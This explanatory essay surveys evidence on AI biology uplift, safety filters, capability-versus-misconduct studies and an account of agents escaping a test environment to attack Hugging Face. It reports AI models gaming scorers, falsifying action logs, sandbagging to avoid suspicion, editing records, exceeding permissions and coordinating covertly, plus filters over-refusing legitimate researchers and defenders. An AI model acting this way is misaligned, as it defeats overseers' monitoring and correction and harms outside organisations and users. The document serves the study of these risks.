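In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models help novices with physical laboratory work. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience, and gave them five tasks that together model the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 participants to a group that could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters turned off. The other 76 had only the internet. Participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory in four-hour sessions over eight weeks, and nobody taught them any technique. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

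Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better on some of the individual tasks. In cell culture (keeping cells alive and growing), 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers also divided the work into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on all but one.

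Because so few people finished, the researchers later pooled the results of all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 (a 26% reduction in the success rate) to 2.62 (a 162% increase). They also estimated an 85.5% probability that AI provides any benefit.

The trial was too small to settle the question. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Such a doubling would have meant nine or ten successes in the AI group, compared with five in the other, and chance can easily hide a difference of four or five people. The trial could have detected an extremely large benefit from AI, but its finding of "no significant difference" does not rule out a smaller one.

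The result does make very large effects unlikely for the models and novices tested. This surprised the specialists and experienced forecasters, who had predicted, on average, that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would finish. Some of them lowered their estimates of the risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, respondents associated a future finding of fivefold uplift with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. A fivefold effect is well outside the interval that Hong and colleagues found for a typical task.

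No randomised laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to have reported results, so the best laboratory evidence is still about models more than a year old. Reflection AI describes early-stage laboratory trials. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) sets out a much larger comparison, with 527 teams of non-specialists using either a pre-release model or the internet.

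### Why good answers did not become finished work

The usual explanation is *tacit knowledge*, skill that people learn by doing and find hard to put into words. Both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model, which makes sense if they needed to watch someone do the work.

Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, think that people overrate this barrier because the term covers skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a novice can learn basic manual techniques in days or weeks, while diagnosing a failure that no manual covers takes years of experience. The trial partly supports them. More than half of the internet group succeeded at cell culture, a task the researchers had expected to be hard without a mentor. But only nine of the 153 participants completed the whole core sequence, so a novice who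 can do one part of the work usually can't do all of it.

Bad advice was another obstacle. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the participants' conversations and notebooks for one of the tasks. The original analysis had recorded 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right materials, of whom only 12 (21%) completed the task. But many of the 56 had also requested wrong materials, and only 29 used the right materials and method in their last attempt. Of those 29, 41% succeeded. That figure may overstate novices' practical skills, because the people who chose correctly were probably also more careful in the laboratory. Still, 27 of the 44 failures that had looked like poor laboratory technique, or about 61%, began with a wrong choice of materials or method that someone could have made correctly on a computer.

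According to Rodriguez and colleagues, the models of 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. This makes the trial less reassuring. A better model would have helped little if the novices had failed only because they lacked manual skill, but they also received wrong advice, which a better model would give less often.

Novices also have to know what to ask and which answers to trust. In Zhang's study, models working alone often did better than novices using them. In the laboratory trial, people who used AI more did not succeed more often at cell culture, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, even though images could have shown the model what had gone wrong. Over the eight weeks, the AI group came to see the model as less useful, while people without access became more convinced that it would have helped them.

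The trial did not test whether participants could get materials, because the researchers supplied them along with the laboratory. This made the work easier than it would be for a criminal. War on the Rocks' *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* argues that AI will not let anyone manufacture a virus without access to vital parts of the biology supply chain. Suppliers can limit that access, for example by checking customers and orders for synthetic DNA. CSIS complained in 2026 that the US government had not finished updating its framework for these checks. A more recent item in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks* says the US has imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, to "tempered praise" from biosecurity experts. Controls like these work no matter how good the models get, as long as suppliers apply them.

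### One model on different ladders

CSIS uses a ladder and a gate to explain why the same model can pose very different risks depending on who uses it. The gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a person or group. The rungs of the ladder are whatever they need to reach it, such as money, expertise, equipment, materials and staff. Everyone starts with some rungs. AI can add others by explaining a method or finding an error, but it cannot supply a laboratory.

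A novice who learns to do several of the steps in making a biological weapon with AI's help may still be far from able to make one. A trained biologist with a laboratory may be missing only one or two steps, so the same amount of help could be enough. Average uplift among novices is therefore a poor guide to the danger from experts, who are fewer but start with much more skill. For a state weapons programme, which already employs specialists, the main effect may be to save time.

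Most of the evidence on experts comes from AI developers. OpenAI and Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, had GPT-5 improve a standard laboratory method over several rounds of experiments. The novices could also use GPT-5 in the last two weeks of the trial, but they had no comparable success.

Anthropic ran a defensive exercise with its model Claude Mythos 5. Six biologists with doctorates each worked with an AI expert to plan protection against an imaginary crop disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease. Two of the three non-specialist teams beat all three specialist teams. The teams had 16 hours to write plans that graders estimated would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

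With only six teams, this result is weak evidence that the non-specialists were better. If all six had been equally good, two non-specialist teams would still have come top one time in five. But even equal performance would be remarkable, because it would mean that the model had made up for years of specialist training. Like the written tests, the exercise was done only on paper. In a separate trial on catastrophic scenarios, all five teams' plans had critical gaps.

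War on the Rocks reports that Anthropic disclosed five cases in which users hid their countries while asking Claude for help with enhancing pathogens or toxins. These cases show that some people are already seeking such help, but not that any of them were close to succeeding.

### Precaution without proof

As long as models did worse than specialists on biology tests, developers could cite the scores to argue that the models were unable to cause serious harm. The scores no longer support that argument, and the laboratory evidence is too weak to support it instead. The largest developers have responded by adding safeguards before anyone has proved that they are necessary.

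When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it rated the system High for biology, the rating for systems that could meaningfully help novices cause severe biological harm. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence of this ability and was applying the rating as a precaution. Anthropic had made a similar decision about Claude Opus 4 two months earlier. It wrote in its *System card* (2025) that it could not rule out dangerous uplift, so it released the model with the stronger safeguards that its policy requires in that case.

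Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the first, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use known types of weapon that could cause a catastrophe. It crosses the second, CB-2, if it can replace the rare experts a well-resourced team would need to develop a new type.

In June 2026, the company found it hard to be sure whether Mythos 5 had crossed CB-1, but treated it as having done so. In response, it used real-time filters, limited access and protected the model against theft. It concluded that the model had not crossed CB-2, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models. Mythos 5 was weak at generating ideas and recovering from serious errors, but could probably speed up an expert team and improve its chances of success.

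That conclusion depends heavily on human judgement. MCNAIR's outside review of the evidence on the later Mythos 5.1 found that most of Anthropic's case rested on exercises in which people saw the model fall short in strategic judgement, original ideas and reliable technical guidance. Such exercises are slow and small, and their results depend on how well the participants use the model. Anthropic also relies on extra safeguards that block certain biology tasks in Claude Fable 5.1, the version for general use (*System Card*, 2026).

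Most of the people these measures hinder are honest researchers. Claude Opus 4 refused more than half of the questions on SecureBio's test of methods that any molecular biology laboratory needs. It had the highest score of any model on the questions it answered, so a student with a routine problem lost access to the best available help. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it said it had put broad coverage ahead of precision to launch sooner. Every delay to vaccine or drug research is a real loss, while the attack that a filter might prevent may never happen.

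The objection is stronger if the filters also fail to stop misuse, because they then annoy honest users while providing little protection. In Zhang's study, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 sometimes announced a refusal and then gave a partly correct answer.

The best reply is METR's argument, in its post on the trial, that companies should build safeguards before a study shows that they need them, because good filters take months to develop. The trial took four people more than a year to organise and run, and companies released four new frontier models in that time. A developer who waits for proof will therefore get it for a model its customers no longer use. Starting early also leaves time to reduce false refusals, and vetted researchers can get wider access in the meantime, as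 Anthropic plans for Mythos 5.

How much precaution makes sense also depends on whether a developer can correct a mistake. METR thinks a few months of higher risk may be tolerable for a closed model if misuse is unlikely, since its developer can tighten the filters later. The case for acting without proof is much stronger for open-weight models, because their developers can't make that correction. Governments can also invest in defences that place no limits on researchers. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab has £100 million of public money, and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, partly to speed up work on vaccines and medicines.

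Better evidence would make the trade-off easier to judge. METR proposes laboratory trials about every six months, each covering several models. Finding people who can run these trials is harder than funding them. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, less than the estimated $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, a leading set of biology questions.

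## Whether more capable models behave better or worse

A capable model can help a criminal or a careless novice do harm, but it can also do harm that nobody asked for, such as breaking a rule to finish a job. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes Claude Mythos Preview as the company's best-behaved model so far, but also as the one that probably carries the greatest risk of doing such unrequested harm.

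### A better guide on a harder climb

In April 2026, Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model "on essentially every dimension we can measure", meaning that the model's behaviour came closest to what the company intended. Anthropic also believed that the model did not consistently pursue any significant hidden goals.

The company used the analogy of a mountain guide to explain how such a model could also be the riskiest. An experienced guide is more careful than a novice, but clients hire experienced guides for harder climbs and can follow them to more dangerous places, so the overall risk can be higher despite the extra care.

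Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview widely, often with more access and fewer human checks than they had allowed earlier models. It was also much better at programming and cybersecurity, which made it better at getting around restrictions. Its rare failures could be serious. In the expected-harm formula, the rate of harmful attempts had apparently fallen while the other factors had grown, roughly as expected from Greenblatt's mechanisms. Anthropic judged the overall risk very low, but higher than for its previous models.

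Much of that added risk comes from people's decisions. A climbing company could keep its best guide on easy slopes, and an AI company could keep its best model on work that a person reviews line by line, though this would make the model much less useful. Anthropic's limited release was a step in that direction. The comparison makes AI look a little better than it should, because a guide shares the danger with clients who chose to climb, while an AI agent's mistakes may hurt people who never agreed to rely on it.

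### What Anthropic saw and what it could not see

The worst incidents happened when the model was stuck on a difficult task. Anthropic saw it take reckless measures to finish and, in rare cases, apparently try to hide what it had done. All the severe incidents involved early versions, before some of the most effective changes to the training, which is reassuring about the final version. But those early versions were already doing real work inside the company and for some outside testers, and Anthropic admits that it did not know how risky the model was when internal use began.

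The company responded with new training exercises that penalised the model for gaining unauthorised access, for destructive clean-ups and workarounds, and for going beyond the task. The exercises gave no reward for finishing the job, because that could have taught the model to misbehave more discreetly. They differed from both the company's tests and the jobs where the problems had occurred, so any improvement on those tests and jobs had to come from a more general change in behaviour.

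Two outside groups found that early versions of Mythos Preview behaved worse than its predecessors in some situations. Andon Labs had models run a simulated business with instructions to maximise profit, and Mythos Preview was much more aggressive than Claude Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6. The other group gave models a half-finished AI research project that already contained small acts of sabotage, and Mythos Preview was more than twice as likely as Opus 4.6 to continue the sabotage. Both set-ups were artificial, and in the second the model did not have to think of the sabotage itself. Still, the results show that "best-aligned" describes the model's overall behaviour and does not hold in every situation.

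Mythos Preview was also slightly better at acting in secret. A test called SHADE-Arena gives a model an ordinary job and a secret side task, and measures how often it completes the side task without a monitor noticing. When the models wrote out long reasoning, earlier ones succeeded about 0% of the time and Mythos Preview about 3.8%. When the testers told Mythos Preview to attempt only tasks it was confident of hiding, it attempted just one and succeeded about 35% of the time. The same instruction lowered its success rate on a similar in-house test, so the 35% may have been luck. The UK's AISI also finds that frontier models are getting harder to monitor.

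The company is confident partly because the model is bad at acting covertly, so it would probably give itself away if it were pursuing a hidden goal. This argument depends partly on the model's inability to hide what it does, and it will weaken if models keep getting better at that.

Anthropic measured almost all of these results itself. It also trained the model, chose most of the tests, interpreted the results and removed some passages from the public report. Its admissions of error make the account more believable, but the errors weaken some of the evidence. In about 8% of training episodes, a technical fault exposed the model's private reasoning to the scoring software. The model could have learned to write reasoning that would score well, and Anthropic does not know how much effect this had.

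A good record with earlier models also becomes weaker evidence about the next one as capability grows faster. Such a record is normally somewhat reassuring, because a developer makes the new model in much the same way. But Anthropic gave it less weight than before, because the jump in capability from Opus 4.6 was larger than those between previous releases.

Later models also show that a developer cannot assume its next model will behave at least as well as its last. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 behaved slightly worse than Mythos Preview. In September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its permissions. An agent with that fault might change files that it was only supposed to read. Two cases are too few to establish a trend, and the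 second also shows that testing can stop a release.

### Safety scores that partly measure capability

Comparing models from many developers avoids relying on one company's account of its own product, but it creates a new difficulty. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues found that most benchmarks meant to measure safety mainly track general capability. A developer could therefore train a more capable model and cite its higher score as progress on safety without having done any work on safety. A few of the benchmarks they studied were only weakly related to capability.

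In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) looked for the same problem in tests of AI agents. They ran four safety benchmarks on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025, and measured each model's knowledge with two standard exams, one on general knowledge and one on difficult science. They then compared the models' rankings on different tests. A rank correlation of 1 means two tests put the models in the same order, −1 means the reverse order, and 0 means no consistent relation.

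One of the benchmarks, R-Judge, tests whether a model can judge from a record of another agent's actions whether they were unsafe. Models with higher general-knowledge scores were more accurate, with a correlation of 0.71. Spotting a danger requires knowledge, so this makes sense, but it is weak evidence of what the model would do in the agent's place. R-Judge's main score is also flawed, because a program that answers "unsafe" every time scores 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models with valid results.

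AgentHarm has the opposite bias. It tests agents on harmful tasks and counts any task they fail to complete as safe, whether they refused it or were unable to do it. Llama-3.1-8B had the best safety score among 18 models and the second-lowest score on the science exam, so its safety score may reflect frequent refusals or just an inability to do the tasks.

A model's safety score can rise because the model now understands danger, or fall because it can now complete a harmful task, even if its willingness to do harm hasn't changed. To study that willingness, a researcher needs a situation in which every model is able to misbehave.

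### Blackmail, leaks and forbidden tools

Wang and colleagues came closer to this with 100 decisions in fictional scenarios where a model could blackmail someone or leak information. Mistral Large did one or the other in 85% of its decisions, and OpenAI's o3-mini did so in 1%.

Across 21 models, knowledge scores correlated at −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks, so more knowledgeable models tended to behave worse. The same scores correlated at +0.60 with success at ordinary customer-service tasks. On this evidence, a company that picked the best model for the work would also tend to get one that was more likely to blackmail.

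The researchers then added more models, and the pattern faded:

| Group of models | Number | Correlation between knowledge and avoiding misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| Original group | 21 | −0.44 |
| First additions | 6 | +0.54 |
| Second additions | 13 | +0.01 |
| All models | 40 | −0.16 |

There is not enough evidence to conclude that the link has disappeared in newer models, because the 95% interval for the change in the correlation runs from −0.25 to +0.78, which includes zero. The combined group also contains the 21 models that first suggested the pattern, so it is not an independent check. The data are consistent with anything from no relation to a moderate tendency for more capable models to behave worse. Even a correlation of −0.44 would account for only about a fifth of the variation in the models' ranks, and −0.16 for less than 3%.

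The answer also depends on the type of misconduct. Wang and colleagues tested how well models resist *jailbreaks*, prompts that try to trick them into ignoring their safety training. Knowledge and resistance were barely correlated in the original group (0.08), but the correlation was 0.34 among 41 models, so more knowledgeable models resisted somewhat better. A model could be harder for a criminal to misuse but no less likely to misbehave on its own.

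*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) gave every model the same harmful option. Each of its 979 scenarios has a safe tool and a forbidden one, either of which would complete the task, and the instructions explain the damage the forbidden tool would do. The safe tool fails every time the model uses it, while the model gets up to 12 increasingly urgent messages about, for example, a deadline, lost revenue or its own replacement. Because the forbidden tool is easy to use, a model's choice reveals little about its skill.

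Of the 12 models, o3 used the forbidden tool least, in 10.5% of scenarios, and Gemini 2.5 Pro used it most, in 79.0%. The average was 18.6% without pressure and 46.9% with it. Gemini 2.0 Flash's rate rose from 3.7% to 77.8%, so it would have seemed one of the safest models if tested only without pressure. The agents had no permitted way to finish the job, so these rates should be much higher than in everyday use.

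The correlation with general quality, as measured by users' votes on the comparison site LMArena, was only about 0.10. The paper's text says safety rises slightly with quality, while its chart caption says misconduct does, but the correlation is so small that its sign hardly matters. Sehwag and colleagues conclude that capability and propensity are largely separate, but 12 models are too few to support that conclusion. A standard 95% interval around 0.10 would run from about −0.50 to 0.64, which includes substantial relations in either direction.

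When asked, the models said in more than 99% of cases that they were not allowed to use the forbidden tool, but they often used it anyway. Giving the tool a harmless-sounding name raised o4-mini's rate from 15.8% to 59.3%, even though the warning about its effects stayed the same. Because the models already understood the rule, better understanding alone is unlikely to fix this kind of misconduct.

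### Larger and smaller models from one company

Comparing models from the same company removes some of the differences between developers. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) includes such comparisons in a test of 12 models in 40 workplace scenarios. In each scenario, the agent has a target that is hard or impossible to reach honestly. In one, it has to invite at least 50 patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 qualify. Another 25 have a laboratory result just above the limit, and the agent can edit their records. MiniMax-M2.7 decided, without evidence, that those 25 results were typing errors and replaced them.

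Each scenario has two versions, one that requires the agent to meet the target and one that only makes meeting it attractive. Four AI models judged how serious each agent's misconduct was. None judged its own runs, and no human checked the scores. The violation rate ranged from zero for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20, and nine of the 12 models had rates of at least 25%.

Two families allowed a comparison by size:

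| Family | Smaller model's violation rate | Larger model's violation rate | Runs where only the larger model misbehaved | Runs where only the smaller one did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss (20 and 120 billion parameters) | 28.8% | 36.2% | 10 | 4 |
| Qwen3.6 (27 billion parameters and Max-Preview) | 43.8% | 28.8% | 1 | 13 |

The decline in gpt-oss could easily be chance, so it is only weak evidence that larger models can be worse. If the two gpt-oss models were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 4 would still happen about 18% of the time. The improvement in Qwen is fairly convincing, because a split at least as uneven as 13 to 1 would happen only about 0.2% of the time if the two Qwen models were equally good. Both calculations treat the two versions of a scenario as independent, which makes the evidence look somewhat stronger than it is.

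Individual runs show how greater ability can lead to worse conduct. One scenario about grading students had a target pass rate of at least 85%. The smaller gpt-oss model ran the grading program and got 71%. The larger one read the program's code, found that it could change the pass mark, and tried different marks until everyone passed. The smaller model never found this way to cheat, so it may not have been any more honest.

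Qwen's larger model, by contrast, put the patient's needs ahead of its target. The task was to order medical tests for a patient with severe abdominal pain and fever while keeping costs down. The smaller model ordered cheap laboratory tests that met the target. The larger one recognised that the patient might need urgent surgery and ordered a scan, even though this meant failing the cost target. In both families, the larger model understood more about its situation, but whether this helped depended on how it used that understanding.

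Li and colleagues also compared nine models with their predecessors, and the results show neither a general decline nor steady improvement. The violation rate rose in four families and fell in five, but only two of the changes were clearly larger than sampling noise, and both were increases. Grok's rate rose from 40.0% to 62.8% between versions 4.1 and 4.20, and GPT's from 6.3% to 21.2% between versions 5.1 and 5.5. The results were better for average severity, on which GLM, MiniMax and Gemini Pro clearly improved and only Grok clearly got worse.

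A small change in setting could affect behavior more than a new generation of models does. In one scenario, the agent checked research data for a journal submission, and in another it did nearly the same job for a grant renewal. The same 12 models misbehaved in 66.7% of runs in the first scenario and 4.5% in the second. A benchmark with a different mix of scenarios could easily rank the models in a different order.

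### When training rewards bad advice

All these studies tested finished models. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) instead trained 11 small models, of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, to see which would learn to behave badly. They used *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries several answers and training makes the ones with higher rewards more likely.

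The reward came from another language model playing a user. Half of these simulated users gave sensible feedback, while the other half wanted to hear something harmful or one-sided, such as encouragement to start smoking, and rated answers accordingly. A model could still earn good ratings from this second group by being kind and personal without giving bad advice. The researchers measured how much worse each model treated these users than the others.

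| Training situation | How the model could recognise a susceptible user | Correlation between model size and harmful exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy chatbot | A description of the user's character | −0.84 |
| General advice chatbot | The wording of the user's message | +0.81 |
| Political questions | The wording of the user's message | +0.72 |

Larger models were much less likely to exploit vulnerable users in the therapy setting, but much more likely to in the other two. Eshuijs and colleagues changed individual features of the settings and traced the reversal to the role they gave the model and to how openly the prompt revealed the user's weakness. Every model can probably use an explicit description of the weakness, so the larger models likely exploit it less because they have better safety habits. When the only clue is in the wording, a model probably has to be fairly capable to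 notice whom it could exploit.

This is stronger evidence than a single correlation because the same 11 models were tested in all three situations, and the correlation still changed direction. Any general claim that larger models are safer, or less safe, would have been wrong in at least one situation. But the largest model was far smaller than frontier models, and the users were simulated, so the effects may not be the same size in current systems.

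The method of training matters as well. These models were trained only on their own answers, which partly protected the well-behaved ones from learning bad behavior. A model that almost never encourages smoking, for example, is rarely rewarded for doing so. Training on answers from another source removes that protection. Existing safety tests were mostly poor at predicting which models would learn to exploit. Scores for resisting jailbreaks, for example, were almost unrelated to later exploitation (correlations between −0.09 and +0.21). Tests for flattery predicted it better, but mainly where exploitation depended on guessing what the user wanted to hear.

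### What a correlation between models can show

A strong correlation across only a few models can be due to chance. In an early comparison of seven models, Wang and colleagues found what looked like a trade-off between two kinds of safety, with a correlation of −0.64. Across 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When they drew random groups of seven from those 18, a quarter had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

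Adding models does not help if the companies that make them differ in other ways. Suppose that two companies each make three models, with these invented results:

| Company | Capability score | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 10% |
| A | 50 | 8% |
| A | 60 | 6% |
| B | 70 | 40% |
| B | 80 | 35% |
| B | 90 | 30% |

Within each company, the more capable a model is, the better it behaves. But across all six models, the rank correlation between capability and violations is +0.54, so capability appears to make behaviour worse. This happens because company B is less careful and happens to make the stronger models. Differences between companies could also hide a harmful effect of capability in real data, if the companies with the strongest models also spent the most on safety.

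Wang and colleagues found that models with similar knowledge scores differed in safety from one company to another. Within companies, the correlation between knowledge and avoiding blackmail or leaks was positive at some and negative at others, averaging −0.14. Each company contributed only a few models, so these figures are imprecise, but they suggest that a developer's choices affect behaviour at least as much as capability does. This is encouraging because developers can change those choices.

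A correlation near zero would mean that a stronger model is about as likely to misbehave as a weaker one in the same situation. Greater capability could still increase harm. Under the expected-harm formula, behaviour would have to improve to offset the stronger model's wider use and greater success, and none of these studies found that it reliably does.

### Models that recognise a test

Some models can tell when they are being tested and may behave differently as a result. If more capable models are better at recognising tests, they could look safer than they are, and a comparison across models would underestimate how much misconduct rises with capability. A model could also look more dangerous than it is if it realises that a blackmail scenario is fictional, treats it as a story, and does something it would not do to a real person.

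Anthropic tried to measure how awareness of being tested affected Mythos Preview's behaviour by suppressing the internal activity linked to recognising a test. The model then became modestly more likely to go along with harmful instructions and misuse, while deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. This suggests that awareness of testing made the model look somewhat better, but not that it would otherwise behave completely differently. Anthropic did not use the method in its most realistic tests, and it has no direct proof that the method would expose a model that misbehaved only when it believed the situation was real.

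During a test of its ability to do AI research, Mythos Preview also found several ways to get an unfairly good score and deliberately submitted a lower-scoring one to seem less suspicious. This was seen in a single transcript, and Anthropic still thinks it unlikely that the model distorted its tests in general. But a model that manages its scores this way could undermine evidence about its capability as well as its behaviour.

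Anthropic therefore relies most on monitoring real use inside the company, where there is no test for the model to recognise. Through this monitoring, it discovered the most worrying behaviour of the early versions, which its tests had not revealed. But ordinary work contains few extreme situations, and a developer learns from real use only after giving the model real access.

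## The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026

On 8 July 2026, OpenAI restarted internal cybersecurity tests without running the monitors that read its models' written reasoning. Within days, agents from those tests left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI calls the episode a "warning shot" and says that no human directed the agents' actions.

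ExploitGym, the test that led to the attack, requires an agent to use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden code. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages and about 700 joined the attack, as Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

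The three spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they say the report notes any removal that was important to their conclusions. They mostly studied the week from 7 to 13 July. Their review did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or the extent of the damage, so the evidence on those comes mainly from the two companies involved.

### From the first warnings to detection

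| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves a first note for other agents |
| 26 May | An agent reaches the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security alert leads OpenAI staff to the agents' messages |
| 4 July | The agents' activity crashes an internal service, which OpenAI rebuilds |
| 8 July | Testing resumes, and agents start exchanging messages again |
| 11 July | Agents enter Hugging Face's production systems |
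| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off their access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who is behind it |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and says so publicly |

Hugging Face stopped the intruders two days after they got in. In an analysis on his website, Philipp Dubach counts 17,613 recorded actions over the whole campaign. Kumari reports in *Decoded* that when the company's security team tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the models' safety filters kept blocking the requests because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers. The team used an open-weight model instead. As with the biology filters, a safeguard against misuse blocked legitimate users, this time during an emergency.

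OpenAI was much slower. The alert that made it stop the tests came 54 days after the first unauthorised internet access, even though one internal team had noticed some of the activity in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the staff who investigated the June alert decided the test could continue. OpenAI says the leaders who dealt with the July crash did not know how much the agents were communicating.

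The attack was also weakening on its own. Wijk and colleagues found that many agents' runs had ended by the morning of 12 July, including those of every central coordinator they identified. Activity against Hugging Face then fell sharply, a day before the company cut off access. Hugging Face's defenders deserve credit for catching the attack, but they did not face the swarm at full strength for long.

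According to Axios, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had tampered with its public models or datasets, and OpenAI says its customers' data was unaffected.

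In the expected-harm formula, the damage from this success was low compared with the access the agents gained, largely because of what they were looking for. An attacker who wanted to hurt people could have tried to alter software that other companies download from Hugging Face.

OpenAI locked away the internal model that had carried out most of the attack and paused reinforcement learning on the models it planned to release. The pause lasted two weeks, and the largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026). Under OpenAI's new rules for severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

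### What the agents were looking for

Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. The agents had read a paper about ExploitGym and believed that such a scorer would check whether they had found each task's hidden code in the intended way. Early reports said that they broke in to steal the answers to their test, but most of them no longer needed the answers. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had worked out how to produce the hidden code for any task.

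OpenAI's summary gives more weight to agents searching for solutions online, which Greenblatt lists among the lesser motives. The agents were cheating on either account, but trying to defeat the scorer is more worrying than copying an answer because it targets the way people check a model's work. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved the agents' scores.

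The agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. More than 7% of the transcripts the investigators studied contained false entries, all small and easy to notice. The agents meant to deceive the automated scorer and rarely seemed to be trying to deceive humans, but the false entries could still have misled a person reading the records.

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, describes the breach as a model doing exactly what it was told, in ways nobody anticipated. Her description fits the agents' general aim but not all of their reasoning. Some wrote that attacking an outside company was probably unauthorised but carried on. Others called it unethical and refused, and a few took steps to stop the transfer of private data. As in PropensityBench, the models often recognised the rule they were breaking.

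Refusals were rare among the agents that got involved. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board at its height joined the attack. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, no more than 3.5% of them joined. The overall rate was low mostly because few agents ever found the board, so a test of isolated agents could have made the model look far safer than it was when agents were in contact with each other.

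Townhall's *New Report Alleges That OpenAI's Rogue-AI Attack Was Actually a Human Failure* (2026), an opinionated summary of an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, objects that the supposed army was one model run 1,200 times. Two models took part, but the objection is mostly right, and the lack of variety is a reason for concern. Seven hundred people would have had different scruples, and some would probably have reported the break-in to the police. Copies of one model share the same weaknesses, so an argument that persuades one copy is likely to persuade hundreds.

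### Capability, training and human error

Part of the attack required skills that models had only recently gained. The agents found several previously unknown flaws and combined them to move through the systems of more than one organisation. Claude Opus 4.6, released five months earlier, had never finished AISI's simulated attack on a company network, so it and its predecessors probably could not have escaped the same test environment.

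The agents also achieved things together that Wijk and colleagues think even a long-lived agent of similar ability could not have achieved alone. Some deliberately risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. This collaboration is a problem for inability arguments, since developers usually test one agent at a time. However, the investigators found that the agents' coordination sometimes broke down into conflict. OpenAI quotes one agent's message about others that were blocking its work and had ignored requests to pause.

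Greenblatt estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for about 5% of the activity. Most of the rest came from what the investigators call the "highly-persistent internal model", which was similar to Sol in scale, although OpenAI had described it in July as more capable. Its persistence may have mattered as much as its skill, but the two models' shares of the activity are only loosely comparable unless they had similar numbers of agents in the test.

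OpenAI's training had probably strengthened this tendency. In one training run that contributed to the internal model, agents increasingly looked for hidden files and scoring code, and some earned rewards by cheating. One agent was supposed to recreate a program but used an unknown flaw to copy the original, and it received a high reward. Unauthorised communication between agents also increased during training. OpenAI says that rewarding such behaviour may have contributed to the incident. This caution is appropriate because OpenAI reports no comparison with a model trained without those rewards.

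The test gave the agents a reason to cheat, because it included 198 tasks, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of these may have no solution. They made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. Anthropic had similarly found that early versions of Mythos Preview behaved worst when they were stuck. OpenAI now plans to reward models for reporting that a task is broken or for stopping safely.

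Human decisions account for the rest. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards to measure what the models could do. It later found that the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT can reduce how often a model attacks its surroundings in this test by more than a factor of 100. As a crude estimate, a hundredfold reduction would leave seven out of 700 agents, and those seven might never have found one another.

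OpenAI also says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. This is less impressive because the company had improved its monitoring knowing about this incident. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and in June nobody stopped the test.

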